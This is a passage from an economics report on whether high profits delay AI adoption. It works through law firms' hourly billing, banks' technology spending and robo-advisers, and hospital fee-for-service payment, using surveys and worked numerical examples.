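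Size and management can also raise both profit and AI use. A large firm can spread the cost of setting up AI over more sales. Well-run firms may earn more and adopt AI sooner. *More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) links adoption in Britain to one part of good management, setting targets.

A made-up example shows how badly this could mislead a survey. Suppose that half of 200 firms are well managed, that good management makes both high margins and AI adoption more likely, and that a high margin always makes a firm less likely to adopt:

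| Firms that adopt AI | High margin | Low margin |
|---|---|---|
| Well managed | 40 of 80 (50%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Badly managed | 2 of 20 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| All firms | 42 of 100 (42%) | 28 of 100 (28%) |

A high profit margin lowers the AI adoption rate by ten percentage points among both well-managed and badly managed firms. But a survey that did not measure management would show that high-margin firms adopt AI more often (42% versus 28%), and readers might wrongly conclude that profit speeds adoption.

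### A study that could settle it

To test whether higher margins delay AI adoption, researchers would need a change in firms' margins that was unrelated to how well the firms were run or how useful AI was to them. Suppose a public insurer corrects an old error in its price list and pays 20% more for one type of medical scan. Clinics that mostly perform that scan now have higher margins but the same managers, patients and rivals. Researchers could compare their AI adoption with that of clinics that mostly perform other scans, after checking that both groups had been adopting AI at the same pace before the change.

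Researchers would have to measure more than whether a clinic used AI. They could also record staff time per scan, the number of employees and how many steps of the work AI had taken over. Better-paid clinics should reorganise more slowly than the others if high margins slow adoption, and faster if profit mainly pays for adoption. They might buy AI just as quickly in either case, so a study that recorded only purchases could miss the effect.

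This design would separate the effect of margins from the effect of competition, which the studies of iron ore and Chinese textiles could not do. Testing the effect of competition in a profession would require a different event, such as one state allowing new kinds of firm to offer legal services while a neighbouring state did not.

In its present form, the Census survey could not track how reorganising affects a business's staffing. It replaces its sample every year, so each business stays in the sample for only about four or five surveys. A clinic that began to reorganise in the spring might leave before anyone could see whether it needed fewer staff.

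## Law: hourly billing and record profits

Lawyers who bill by the hour record almost everything they do at work, so the data on what happens after law firms buy AI is unusually good. The largest firms also have high profits, partner ownership and loyal clients, so the argument that success may delay adoption should apply to them better than to almost any other business.

### How a large firm makes money

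A large law firm sells its lawyers' time for more than the time costs. Salaried lawyers called associates do much of the work, and the equity partners own the firm and share the profit. Many firms, including Kirkland & Ellis, also have non-equity partners. Profit per equity partner is the product of three numbers:

revenue per lawyer × share of revenue kept as profit × lawyers per equity partner

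The hypothetical partnership has eighty lawyers, twenty of them partners, or four lawyers for every partner. Each lawyer brings in $750,000, and the firm keeps 40% of revenue as profit, so profit per partner is $1.2 million.

Half of this comes from the work of salaried lawyers. If the firm's whole $24 million salary bill goes to its sixty salaried lawyers, each costs $400,000 in pay and $150,000 in rent and other expenses. That leaves the partners $200,000 from each salaried lawyer, or $600,000 per partner.

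Lawyers call the ratio of other lawyers to equity partners "leverage". In *Q2 2026 LFFI analysis*, Miranda (2026) measured it in hours. In the second quarter of 2026, associates at American firms worked 1.47 hours and non-equity partners worked 0.91 hours for every hour an equity partner worked. AI that reviews documents and writes first drafts mostly replaces associates' hours, so partners could lose the profit they make on those hours.

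### A 100-hour matter

Suppose a firm charges $1,000 an hour for a matter (a piece of work for a client) that takes 100 hours, so it earns $100,000. AI then cuts the work to 70 hours. What the firm earns from the same 100 hours of lawyers' time depends on how it charges and whether anyone wants the other 30 hours:

| | Hourly billing | Fixed fee of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Freed hours stay idle | $70,000 | $100,000 |
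| Firm sells freed hours at $1,000 each | $100,000 | $130,000 |

If the firm bills by the hour and has no other work, it loses $30,000. It could recover part of that by employing fewer people. If associates cost $300 an hour, cutting 30 hours of their time would save $9,000. If other clients are waiting, the firm can bill the freed hours to them and loses nothing. Under a fixed fee, the firm keeps the saving, either as lower staff costs or as time it can sell to other clients.

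The table does not include the firm's profit, so a rich firm and a struggling one would gain or lose the same amount if they billed the same way and had the same number of clients waiting. Rich firms may even find AI easier to adopt, since a firm that is turning work away can sell the hours AI frees.

At its existing rate, an hourly firm can at best break even on this matter before paying for the software. To earn $100,000 from 70 hours, it would have to charge $1,429 an hour, a rise of 43%. It cannot bill for the hours saved. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, its 2024 guidance on generative AI, tells lawyers who bill by the hour to charge only for time they actually spend. It also warns that an unchanged flat fee may be unreasonable if AI has made the work much faster.

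Firms have some protection because clients already refuse to pay for part of associates' time. Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026) finds that firms collect payment for 85.6% of associates' work. If associates did the whole matter, the firm would collect $85,600. AI could then remove about 14 hours before revenue fell, provided the client paid in full for the remaining hours. With 70 hours remaining, the firm would lose $15,600 instead of $30,000.

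### Profits, rates and spending

Profits at the average large or midsize American law firm rose by 13% in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers. The rates firms negotiated with clients rose by 7.3%, more than twice as fast as inflation. At the 100 highest-grossing firms, the average lawyer's list rate passed $1,000 an hour, compared with about $600 at other firms. Profit per lawyer at those 100 firms was 53.7% higher than in 2019.

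Growth has continued this year. In the second quarter of 2026, profits rose by 12.9%, according to Miranda. *Q2 2026 LFFI analysis* (Arvizu, 2026) reports that rates rose by 7.1%. A Wells Fargo survey of more than 140 firms found that revenue rose by 12.4% and hours worked by 4.8% in the first half of the year, according to LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026). Some of the extra work comes from the AI boom, because companies need lawyers when they build and finance data centres.

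Few people expected demand to stay so strong. In January, Thomson Reuters forecast that hours worked would be shrinking by mid-2026. By August, it said the legal market was on course for its strongest year since 2021.

These firms increased their technology spending by 9.7% in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, their spending on technology and knowledge management (the systems firms use to store and reuse their expertise) was 11.6% higher than a year earlier. Their spending could still be low, but its growth is the opposite of what we would expect if high profits had made partners indifferent to AI.

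### Widespread use and hourly bills

Most lawyers now use AI. In a survey by LexisNexis, which sells AI to lawyers, 94% said they used it for legal work, according to LawFuel's *Big Law Firms Have Been Keeping the AI Savings* (2026). An International Legal Technology Association survey of more than 500 firms found that 94% were "using or exploring" generative AI, up from 80% a year earlier. But Ambrogi's *Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?* (2026) notes that there were only two AI products that at least half of firms reported having fully deployed among their lawyers.

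Adoption figures are much lower when the survey question is stricter. *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms* (Blake, 2026) describes a November 2026 survey in which 28% of firms with at least 20 lawyers said they had fully implemented generative AI across several practice areas, up from 11% a year earlier. Among firms with at least 150 lawyers, the share rose from 23% to 56%. The largest firms tend to be the most profitable, so their higher adoption rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that profit keeps firms from using AI, but their size also makes AI cheaper to install per lawyer.

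The training company BARBRI interviewed ten leaders at nine law firms and found that nearly all had given lawyers AI tools, but almost none could measure the results, according to LawFuel's *BigLaw Spent a Fortune on AI. It Still Bills by the Hour* (2026).

Law firms have barely changed how they bill. Thomson Reuters found that 90% of legal spending still goes through standard hourly arrangements. Small firms show a similar pattern. *Reports of the Billable Hour’s Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds* (Ambrogi, 2026) covers invoices from more than 60,000 mostly American firms that use software from the company 8am. Flat fees made up 15% of these invoices in the first half of 2026, down from 16% a year earlier.

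The kind of work largely determines how firms charge. Flat fees made up 87.7% of invoices at firms handling traffic offences and 64% at immigration firms, but only 6.7% in civil litigation. Differences this large would distort any comparison of AI use in flat-fee and hourly work.

Britain and Ireland may offer a better comparison. Fixed fees cover 53% of matters there and hourly billing 32%, according to Legal Futures' *Inside the UK & Ireland Legal Insights Report 2026*. But these percentages give a house purchase the same weight as a billion-pound lawsuit, so researchers would need to compare the same kind of matter in both places.

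### What Clio and Everlaw found

Two reports from October 2026 seem to conflict on whether AI is good for law firms' income. Clio, which sells software for running law firms, projects that lawyers will bill for 42% of an eight-hour day in 2026, up from 39% in 2025, or about an extra quarter of an hour a day. Among people at firms that use AI, 64% said it had helped revenue, up from 36% the year before. Clio also found that firms using its AI had 8.1% more revenue per lawyer in charge of matters than comparable firms without it, although busy firms may be more likely to buy it.

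Everlaw, which sells software for managing evidence in lawsuits, surveyed 300 in-house lawyers at American companies. Its *In-House Innovation Report* (2026) reports that 86% use generative AI, up from 52% in 2025 and 23% in 2024. The Professions Cloud's *Clients Are Doing the AI Math* (2026) reports that these companies are using AI to cut the work they send to outside lawyers.

Both findings can be right, because Clio describes firms that have found buyers for the hours AI frees, while Everlaw describes clients who no longer need some of those hours. Many of Clio's customers are small firms whose clients have no legal department to take the work back. Each company also benefits from the result it published, since Clio's customers want to hear that AI will raise their revenue and in-house lawyers want to hear that it will cut their costs.

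Pasternak (2026) reports in *New Research* that Everlaw also found that law firms are passing on savings from AI. If so, the discounts have been too small or too rare to stop average rates from rising by 7%. A firm could also raise its rate and still charge less for a matter that takes fewer hours, so hourly rates alone do not measure what clients pay for finished work.

### Banks ask for a share of the savings

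Some of the largest clients have started to demand lower bills. Around 1 September 2026, the Financial Times reported that Citi and Morgan Stanley had told law firms they wanted new payment arrangements, and Goldman Sachs had asked firms how much AI was saving them and wanted a share of the savings. Adam Meshel, who runs Citi's global legal affairs, expects the cost of each deal to fall sharply if AI reduces the time it takes, according to 金融界's *摩根士丹利和花旗要求律所降费 分享AI带来的效益* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report. Citi has begun asking firms to bid for work and state their savings from AI. Meshel thinks a different way of working could be in place within a year.

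Morgan Stanley is moving much of its outside legal work to competitive bidding and alternatives to hourly fees, LawFuel reports. Bidding changes the incentive in the 100-hour example. A firm that needs only 70 hours with AI could bid $80,000 and still earn $1,143 an hour. A rival that needed 100 hours would earn $800 an hour at that price. A firm that refused to use AI would then risk losing the whole matter, which is a bigger loss than the 30 billable hours AI would eliminate.

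Few clients have gone this far. In 2025 research cited by Thomson Reuters, more than 80% of senior in-house lawyers did not require outside firms to use AI, and most clients did not know whether their firms used it. Clients also help preserve hourly billing. Law firms complain that when they propose a fixed price, the client's purchasing staff divide it by the estimated hours and compare the result with last year's rate. Buyers therefore cause some of the delay in moving away from hourly billing, because they find hours easier to compare, even though they would gain from lower prices.

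### Work that moves elsewhere

Clients can also take work away from law firms without first persuading them to change their fees. Taylor (2026), in *9 in 10 in-house legal teams move or consider moving work*, describes a survey by Axiom in which nine in ten legal departments had moved work away from law firms or were considering it. Axiom supplies lawyers to companies as an alternative to law firms, and the figure includes departments that had not yet moved any work.

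Moving work to cheaper firms has already lowered what clients pay for an hour of legal work. Thomson Reuters found that clients spent less per hour on the average legal service in 2025 than in 2024, even though the average firm raised its rates by 7.3%. Suppose a company buys 50 hours from one firm at $1,000 an hour and 50 from another at $600, for an average of $800. If both firms raise their rates by 7% and the company moves 15 hours from the expensive firm to the cheaper one, its average falls to about $792. A forecaster who looked only at firms' rates would miss this drop.

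In-house lawyers do much of the same work as outside lawyers, but they don't bill for their hours, so their employer gains when AI saves time. Thomson Reuters reports that corporate legal departments have led their outside firms in using generative AI since 2022, which suggests that hourly billing affects adoption. The comparison is imperfect because in-house lawyers also work with their own company's data and file fewer documents in court.

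When companies bring legal work in-house and do it with AI, the economy benefits even if law firms change nothing. As with disk drives, a study of the incumbents alone would overstate the delay in adopting AI.

### Firms built around AI

New firms can design their work around AI from the start. Harrington does not expect them to replace elite firms, but they have a lot to offer for repetitive work that involves many documents and is easy to price at a flat fee.

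Law360's *How A Partner-Only Law Firm Uses AI To Replace Associates* describes a firm founded by Michael Pierson and Joel Ferdinand that has no associates. Its partners don't profit from junior lawyers' hours, so they lose no profit when AI does that work. A partner who left an ordinary firm to join this one would give up a share of the profit on associates, but would no longer have to pay them or keep them busy.

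In the United States, a firm owned by lawyers can use as much AI as it likes, as long as its lawyers supervise the work and take responsibility for it. Rules against unlicensed practice limit how much a new firm can do without lawyers, and rules on outside ownership limit how quickly it can raise money, but neither stops lawyers from starting firms with very few staff.

England is more permissive. In 2025 its solicitors' regulator authorised Garfield.Law, which uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. The regulator still holds named solicitors responsible for the work, and it doesn't allow the system to suggest case law, because language models are too likely to invent it. Established firms rarely take on such small claims, so Garfield.Law may mostly serve clients who would otherwise have no lawyer.

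Large incumbents' hours are still growing, so firms like these have not yet taken enough work to reduce the incumbents' total. But they could have more influence than their size suggests if clients use their prices to bargain with other firms.

### False citations and confidentiality

Lawyers have reasons unrelated to profit to be careful with AI. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Harrington points to Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's most prestigious firms, as a more recent warning. He also cites a survey in which more than 80% of leaders at midsize firms said their lawyers were afraid of AI, mainly because they did not trust its output.

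Law firms also worry about confidentiality, because a lawyer who pastes a client's documents into the wrong tool could reveal secrets or weaken the client's right to keep legal advice private. In the International Legal Technology Association's survey, firms ranked generative AI as their second-biggest security challenge in the first year it appeared on the list, after the behaviour of their own staff and ahead of malware.

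These risks probably explain why some lawyers avoid AI for court filings and sensitive documents, but they do not explain much of why firms have been slow to change their pricing. Checking that a case exists takes minutes. If AI saves 30 hours on a matter and a lawyer spends three hours checking every citation, the net saving is 27 hours. Subtler errors, such as a real case that does not support the argument, take longer to find, and firms may keep associates partly to look for them. False citations could therefore slow changes in staffing more than they slow the use of AI.

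Large firms can manage confidentiality by paying for private systems and setting rules. In the survey Blake describes, 95% of firms with at least 150 lawyers had clear policies on using AI in client matters, compared with 26% of solo lawyers. Yet 71% of solo lawyers already use AI for legal work, according to Clio's *Small Law Firms Lag Larger Peers on Using AI to Grow Revenue*, so many of them evidently accept the confidentiality risk without a policy.

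### Which step is late

Most lawyers use AI, and law firms have not been late to buy it. Firm-wide use is still uncommon outside the largest firms but is spreading quickly. Firms have been slower to change their staffing and prices.

Firms are still hiring. The number of lawyers at the average firm grew by 2.9% in 2025. In early 2026, Thomson Reuters' *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026) recorded a 2.7% rise in hours worked but a 0.4% fall in hours per lawyer, its measure of productivity, which implies about 3% more lawyers. Associates' hours rose by 4.3% in the second quarter, while equity partners' hours fell by 1.2%. If firms were using AI mainly to replace junior lawyers, we would expect the reverse.

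This does not prove that partners are resisting change, because a firm with so much demand can sell the hours that AI frees and has little reason to dismiss anyone. The figures also don't measure how much time AI is saving. If AI had cut the time needed for every matter by 5%, a 4.8% rise in hours would mean that firms had completed about 10% more work. If it had saved no time, they would have completed only 4.8% more. A forecaster who used hours to measure output would record 4.8% growth in both cases.

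A fall in demand would be a better test. The hours AI saved would then stay idle, and firms that bill by the hour would have a stronger reason to limit their use of it. But clients would find it easier to insist on lower bills. After the 2008 financial crisis, firms that had been raising rates by 5% to 6% a year were glad to get 2%, and rate growth stayed low for nearly a decade. AI may therefore have little effect on legal prices while demand is strong, then lower them quickly in the next recession. A forecast that assumed the same delay every year would get the timing wrong.

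## Finance: large budgets and personal relationships

Most financial firms do not lose revenue when AI saves time, unlike law firms that bill by the hour. A bank earns the same interest on a loan whether the paperwork takes an hour or a day, and most financial planners charge a percentage of the money they manage. If these firms are slow to adopt AI, it must be for some reason other than lost billable hours.

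JPMorganChase has outside shareholders, more than 300,000 employees and a technology budget of nearly $20 billion. A firm of six financial planners, by contrast, may have little more than a rented office and a few hundred clients who have known the founder for years. The whole argument about success applies to the planning firm, but mainly the part about high profits applies to the bank.

### Who installed cash machines first

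Cash machines offer a good historical test because banks in different towns could buy the same machine but faced very different amounts of competition. In *The Determinants of Technology Adoption*, Hannan and McDowell (1984) estimated how the chance that a bank without cash machines would adopt them in a given period varied with its size, local market and regulation. For example, if 10 of 100 banks install machines in one year and 18 of the remaining 90 do so the next, that chance rises from 10% to 20%.

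Larger banks and banks in concentrated markets, where a few banks hold most of the business, were more likely to adopt. This runs against the argument that successful firms delay adoption, since banks with few rivals would lose the least by waiting.

Later studies suggest why they did not. A cash card is more useful if it works in more places, so a bank with twenty branches can offer its depositors more than a bank with two. Saloner and Shepard, in *Adoption of Technologies With Network Effects*, found that banks adopted cash machines sooner if they had more branches or more deposits, and that the number of branches had the larger effect. *Behind the Diffusion Curve* found that concentration sped up adoption only while few banks in the market had machines, and that a bank became more likely to adopt as more of its neighbours did.

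*The Impact of Technology Adoption on Market Structure* (Hannan and McDowell, 1990) found that banks had some success using automated teller machines to attract rivals' customers. Markets became more concentrated when large banks adopted the machines and less concentrated when small ones did. A leading bank therefore had a reason to adopt before a smaller rival could, much as in Gilbert and Newbery's model.

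Online banking followed a similar pattern. Research that Sullivan and Wang review in *Technology Diffusion* found that larger, younger and better-performing national banks were more likely to offer it. Good management could explain why the better-performing banks were more likely to do so.

These precedents are evidence against the idea that successful banks usually adopt new technology last, but they are weaker evidence about redesigning work around AI. Banks could install cash machines without changing how tellers worked. And unlike a network of cash machines, a chatbot for employees does not become more useful when a bank has more branches.

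### A century of technology and the cost of finance

Even when banks adopt a technology early, their customers may not pay less. The economist Thomas Philippon measured what Americans pay for financial services. If savers earn 5% and borrowers pay 7%, the two-point difference pays for the banks, brokers and fund managers who connect them. Philippon divided the finance industry's total income by the quantity of assets it handled, such as loans, shares and deposits. He also adjusted for borrower quality, because some borrowers take more work to assess than others.

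In *Has the U.S. Finance Industry Become Less Efficient?*, Philippon (2011) concluded that the unit cost of financial intermediation was higher than it had been a century earlier. In the 2012 draft, he estimated it at about 2% of outstanding assets a year and found that it had risen over the previous 30 years, while banks were installing large numbers of computers. He also found constant returns to scale, meaning that handling twice as many assets cost about twice as much. The version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2015 gave a range of 1.5% to 2%, and a year later Philippon wrote that financial services were still surprisingly expensive.

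Philippon suggests that growth in trading, whose value to society is hard to assess, cancelled out the gains from computers. If the cost of a trade falls by 90% and investors trade ten times as often, they spend as much as before. An average of this kind can also leave out improvements in quality, such as being able to pay a bill at midnight.

The estimates give forecasters reason to doubt that AI will make finance cheaper soon after banks start using it. Banks could adopt AI quickly and spend the savings on more trading, more marketing or higher pay. The estimates do not show whether high profits slowed adoption at any firm.

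### Automated investment advisers

Entrants have already tried to undercut human advisers with software. Betterment opened to customers in 2010, and Wealthfront began offering a similar service soon after. A customer answers questions about age, income and attitude to losses, and the software chooses a mix of cheap index funds and rebalances it. Both firms eventually charged about 0.25% a year, while a human adviser commonly charged about 1%. On a $200,000 portfolio, that is $500 a year instead of $2,000.

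Large incumbents took about five years to respond. In 2015 Charles Schwab launched an automated service with no advisory fee. The service kept part of each portfolio in cash, on which Schwab earned interest. In 2022 Schwab paid $187 million to settle regulators' charges that it had misled clients about this. Also in 2015, Vanguard combined software with human advisers for a 0.3% fee, and it soon managed more money this way than either entrant.

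The entrants survived but stayed small. When Wealthfront went public in December 2025, it held more than $80 billion for its customers, about half in cash accounts. Schwab's clients held over $10 trillion, mostly outside its automated service. Some incumbents left the automated business in 2024, when JPMorgan closed its service and Goldman Sachs handed its customers' accounts to Betterment. Small accounts bring in little revenue. A 0.25% annual fee on $20,000 is $50, so a firm that spends $300 on advertising to win such a customer needs six years of fees to recover the money.

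Investors who wanted a cheap portfolio got one, but human advisers still commonly charge about 1%. The money doctors model would predict this for clients who value a trusted adviser. However, human advisers also help with taxes, wills and retirement, so clients may be paying for services the software did not provide.

The early automated advisers chose investments, the easiest part of the job to automate, but could not discuss a divorce or talk a client out of selling in a panic. Today's AI models can have these conversations. The slow growth of automated advice may therefore be a poor guide to how AI advisers will do, unless clients specifically value having a human adviser.

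### What large banks spend and save

JPMorgan is very profitable and spends heavily. It aims to earn a 17% return on its shareholders' tangible equity and expects to spend $19.8 billion on technology in 2026, up 10% from 2025 (Nguyen and Saini, 2026). That is almost a fifth of its planned expenses, though only part of it is for AI. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, says the bank has to invest in AI just to keep up with competitors such as the payments company Stripe, eFinancialCareers reports. Cowen's account, in which dangerous rivals drive adoption, fits JPMorgan better than the success argument does.

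Scale also gives a large bank more reason to invest. In JPMorganChase's *2026 Company Update* (2026), Troy Rohrbaugh, who helps run the company's investment bank, gave the example of currency trading. If AI earned the bank an extra quarter of a basis point (0.0025%) on each trade, it would gain $25 million on $1 trillion of trades, while a rival trading $10 billion would gain $250,000. A system that cost $5 million to build would therefore be well worth the money for the larger bank but not for its rival.

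In the same meeting, Mary Callahan Erdoes, head of asset and wealth management, predicted that AI would favour incumbents, and Marianne Lake, head of consumer banking, listed trust among the bank's advantages. Both had good reason to sound confident, because they were answering an analyst's question about whether AI would hurt the bank, and investors were worried that it would.

Some banks have begun to put a value on their AI. PYMNTS's *Banks Stop Counting AI Hours and Start Counting Returns* (2026) gives figures for Bank of America, Société Générale and Commerzbank, and its *TD Bank Delivers $234 Million in AI Value During Fiscal 2026* (2026) gives one for Canada's TD. Dimon gave JPMorgan's figure in June 2025.

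| Bank | Claimed or expected benefit | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | About $2 billion | About $2 billion |
| Bank of America | $800 million | $400 million |
| TD | $234 million in fiscal 2026 | Not given |
| Société Générale | Up to $669 million of savings by 2029 | Not given |
| Commerzbank | About $557 million a year from 2030 | Not given |

The banks do not all count the same things, and the last two figures are targets. Even JPMorgan's $2 billion was about 2% of the $96 billion it spent in 2025, and according to Dimon it only covered the cost of the AI. Bank of America claims a better return and plans to double its AI budget next year.

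Banks are more cautious on earnings calls with investors. *Listen for the AI number on next week's bank calls* (Maricic, 2026) describes a review of 919 calls by 60 large financial firms since January 2023. Only one firm, the data company S&P Global, gave a dollar figure for what AI had saved or earned it, and that was about $9 million a year from a single tool. Analysts asked for such a figure 29 times without getting one. JPMorgan's finance chief told them savings from AI were hard to prove. Maricic, who sells advice on controlling AI costs, thinks the gains will come later, once firms have invested in new processes and skills.

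Many more employees have access to AI than use it deeply. About 150,000 JPMorgan employees, nearly half its staff, use the bank's in-house language model each week, according to Financial Planning's *JPMorgan invests for new age of competition amid AI fears*. Erdoes described a more thorough change in how people check the bank's controls, which required each of them to read and compare documents of more than 50 pages. A team of 200 tried an AI system built around 80 specific prompts, and the bank then extended it to 3,000 people. The bank has found up to 5,000 more who could use it. Including them, the system would reach about 2.5% of the workforce.

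JPMorgan's headcount rose by 1,289 in 2025, to 318,512. Its chief operating officer, Jennifer Piepszak, says in *Letter to Shareholders* (2026) that the bank will reinvest its productivity gains in growth, and that it is not aiming to reduce headcount, though headcount will probably fall in some jobs. Dimon likewise says that successful investments do not add to the bank's profit margin, because it has to keep reinvesting the gains. If he is right, much of AI's effect on JPMorgan will not show up in its payroll or profit. Customers might get better service instead, which is hard to measure.

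### Limits on coding tools and rising bills

Some banks have pulled back from AI after early enthusiasm. Goldman Sachs encouraged its bankers and traders to build their own applications with AI, then restricted coding tools largely to engineers and quantitative specialists, citing productivity and risk management, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026). One possible risk is that a trader builds a pricing tool, comes to rely on it and then leaves for another bank, and nobody who remains knows how to repair it.

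Other banks have chosen different controls. Japan's MUFG built its own alternative to a commercial coding tool. BNY lets employees build applications on a platform it supervises, and now runs more than 400 such applications. Deutsche Bank gives coding assistants to more than 15,000 developers but holds each developer responsible for the code they submit. These banks are all large and profitable, so profit alone cannot explain why Goldman is stricter than BNY.

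Cost is becoming another reason for restraint. *How banks are looking to tame their growing AI bills* (Place, 2026) reports that AI vendors have changed how they charge and that some banks are balking at the price. Many vendors now charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, so a bank pays more as its staff use AI more. *Beyond token-maxing* (Crosman, 2026) reports that the chief AI officer at U.S. Bank screens each proposed use. Maricic found that AI costs came up on 53% of financial firms' calls last season, up from 3% in late 2022.

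Paying for AI by use discourages trivial uses more than valuable ones. A bank will pay $5 for an AI agent to review a contract if that saves an hour of work worth $80, but it may not pay $5 to tidy up an email. Spending is a poor measure of how deeply a bank uses AI, because the bank could cut its bill by switching to cheaper models or dropping uses that achieved little.

### Wealth managers and advisory boutiques

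A financial planner has more to gain from saving time than a lawyer who bills by the hour. Suppose a planner has 100 clients with $1 million each and charges 1%, for $1 million a year. If AI prepares for meetings and writes up the notes, the planner may have time for 20 more clients, who would bring in another $200,000. But the planner has to find those clients, and people rarely leave an adviser they trust. A planner who is comfortable might prefer to take Fridays off. An economist looking only at revenue would see no benefit from AI, although the planner would be better off.

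Financial planners, like law firms, can rent AI instead of building it. Evident's *AI remakes the org chart* describes Conquest Planning, whose AI analyses a client's finances and drafts a financial plan, so each adviser can handle more clients. Conquest raised $110 million from investors including Goldman Sachs, BNY and Citi's venture arm, and BNY has built the software into its own platform for wealth managers. Evident also found that wealth management tools are among banks' fastest-growing uses of AI.

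Banks that employ their own advisers are giving them AI too. Bank of America (2026) has adapted the technology behind Erica, its assistant for customers, to help advisers at Merrill and its private bank find information. The bank offered automated help to the public first, and customers have used Erica more than 3.2 billion times since 2018. JPMorgan plans to hire more advisers and private bankers this year. Both banks seem to regard AI as a way for their advisers to serve more clients, as we would expect if clients pay for the relationship.

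This evidence shows that AI is available to advisers, but not how much they have changed their work. The Census Bureau groups advisers with banks and insurers, so its high adoption rate for finance does not show whether small, trusted advisers are ahead or behind in adopting AI.

Advisory boutiques, which advise companies on mergers and other deals, have less reason to compete on price. They usually earn most of their fee when a deal closes, however many hours it took. Suppose a company hopes to sell itself for $1 billion and would pay its adviser $10 million. If a well-connected banker could raise the sale price by 2%, the company would gain $20 million, more than the $5 million it would save by choosing a weaker adviser who used AI to halve the fee. A boutique can use AI to draft presentations and financial models with fewer junior staff and keep the savings, but it may not hurry, because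 clients are unlikely to leave over the fee. Several large boutiques have sold shares to the public, so the horizon problem affects them less than it affects law firms.

### Old computer systems and supervisors' rules

Old computer systems, as well as profit, may explain why banks use AI widely but not deeply. Many banks still run on systems that do not connect easily to new tools. JPMorgan is shifting its technology spending from infrastructure to modernising its applications and data so that it can use AI, according to Quartr's *JPMorganChase (JPM) Investor Day 2026 summary*. Doug Petno, another head of its investment bank, told analysts that a bank needs modern systems and data just to compete.

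Replacing a bank's main systems can go badly wrong. When the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new system in 2018, up to 1.9 million customers had trouble getting into them. Regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million. A profitable bank may have kept its old systems partly to avoid this kind of disruption, so old systems are partly tied to the success argument. But a struggling bank with the same systems would face the same technical work with less money to do it.

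Supervisors' rules are a more independent cause of delay. In 2011 two American bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, told banks to keep an inventory of their models, have each model tested by people who did not build it, and monitor models in use. This is harder with a language model, because it may answer the same question differently on different days and its vendor may update it. American lenders must also give rejected applicants specific reasons, so a bank cannot easily hand loan decisions to a system it does not understand.

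Banks use AI even where these rules are strict. JPMorgan has worked on machine learning for more than ten years and uses it to assess credit and detect fraud. The rules probably add months of testing to each new use, and that delay matters more for a technology that changes every few months than it did for older credit models.

Comparing document search with lending inside one bank could help separate the causes of delay. Searching internal documents usually needs less validation than approving loans, though both may depend on the same old systems. If a bank redesigns its document work quickly and its lending slowly, supervision probably explains the difference. If it is slow at both, validation rules cannot be the main cause, and old systems or comfortable profits become more plausible explanations. JPMorgan's document-checking system spread from 200 people to 3,000, which suggests that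 even a very profitable bank can change its work once a tool has proved useful.

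## Medicine: payment rules and uneven adoption

The success argument does not fit many hospitals, because they make too little money for comfortable profits to explain any delay in adopting AI. American hospitals had a median operating margin (the share of revenue left after running costs) of 1.1% for the first nine months of 2026, and nearly half were losing money, according to LaPointe's *Margins hit new low as hospitals brace for uninsured surge* (2026). The rating agency Fitch found a median of 1.5% among the nonprofit hospitals it rated in 2025, according to The NonProfit Times' *NPO Healthcare Revenue Margins Might Have Peaked* (2026). Over 40% of rural hospitals run at a loss, according to Scheetz's *Over 40% of rural hospitals operate at a loss* (2026).

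Other hospitals do well. In 2025, margins averaged 14.7% in the top quarter of hospitals and -1.8% in the bottom quarter, according to *Not a single magic bullet* in Becker's Hospital Review. Specialists can also earn a lot at a hospital that makes almost no profit. Radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. The argument that success can delay adoption could therefore apply to some doctors even where it does not apply to their hospital.

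*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 American hospitals, 81% of which used AI. That share is far above the Census Bureau's figure for all health care businesses, most of which are much smaller. Hospitals with margins in the top fifth were 10.6 percentage points more likely to use AI than the rest, after allowing for size, ownership and several other differences. But among hospitals that already used AI, those with high margins did not use it for significantly more purposes. Money seems to help hospitals start using AI, the opposite of what the success argument predicts.

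For-profit hospitals are not ahead, however. *Private equity ownership and artificial intelligence adoption by hospitals* reports that 34.0% of nonprofit hospitals had adopted AI, compared with 31.4% of hospitals owned by private equity and 8.6% of other for-profit hospitals. These rates are much lower than those in the survey by Richwine and colleagues, so the differences between types of owner are more useful than the rates themselves. Large chains own many for-profit hospitals, so decisions at a few head offices could explain much of the gap.

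### What fee-for-service rewards

Most American health care uses fee-for-service payment, in which an insurer pays a set price for each visit, test or procedure. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, prices doctors' work in relative value units (RVUs), which reflect the time and effort a service normally takes. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a nonprofit that evaluates health technology, held a workshop on how these payment rules affect AI. Its *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026) concludes that fee-for-service discourages tools that reduce visits, and that it raises spending when tools let doctors bill for more.

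Suppose a doctor earns $90 for a ten-minute visit to renew a prescription and $180 for a 30-minute visit about several illnesses. An hour of easy visits brings in $540, and an hour of difficult ones brings in $360. If software takes over the easy visits, the doctor can fill the freed hours only with difficult ones and earns a third less in each of those hours, even with a full waiting room. A law firm with clients waiting, by contrast, could sell its freed hours at the usual rate. Sharif Vakili, a Stanford professor of medicine, makes a similar point in HFMA's *Fee-for-service payment approach creates obstacles to AI adoption by physicians* (2026), warning that AI could take away doctors' easy visits.

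This is a replacement effect, but it comes from insurers' payment rules rather than the clinic's profits. A doctor would lose the same $180 an hour at a failing clinic as at a profitable one, and an insurer could remove the loss by changing what it pays for.

Comparing tools within the same hospitals is therefore a useful test, because some add billable work and others could remove it. The adoption rates in the table come from Richwine and colleagues, and the last column is an inference from how American insurers pay.

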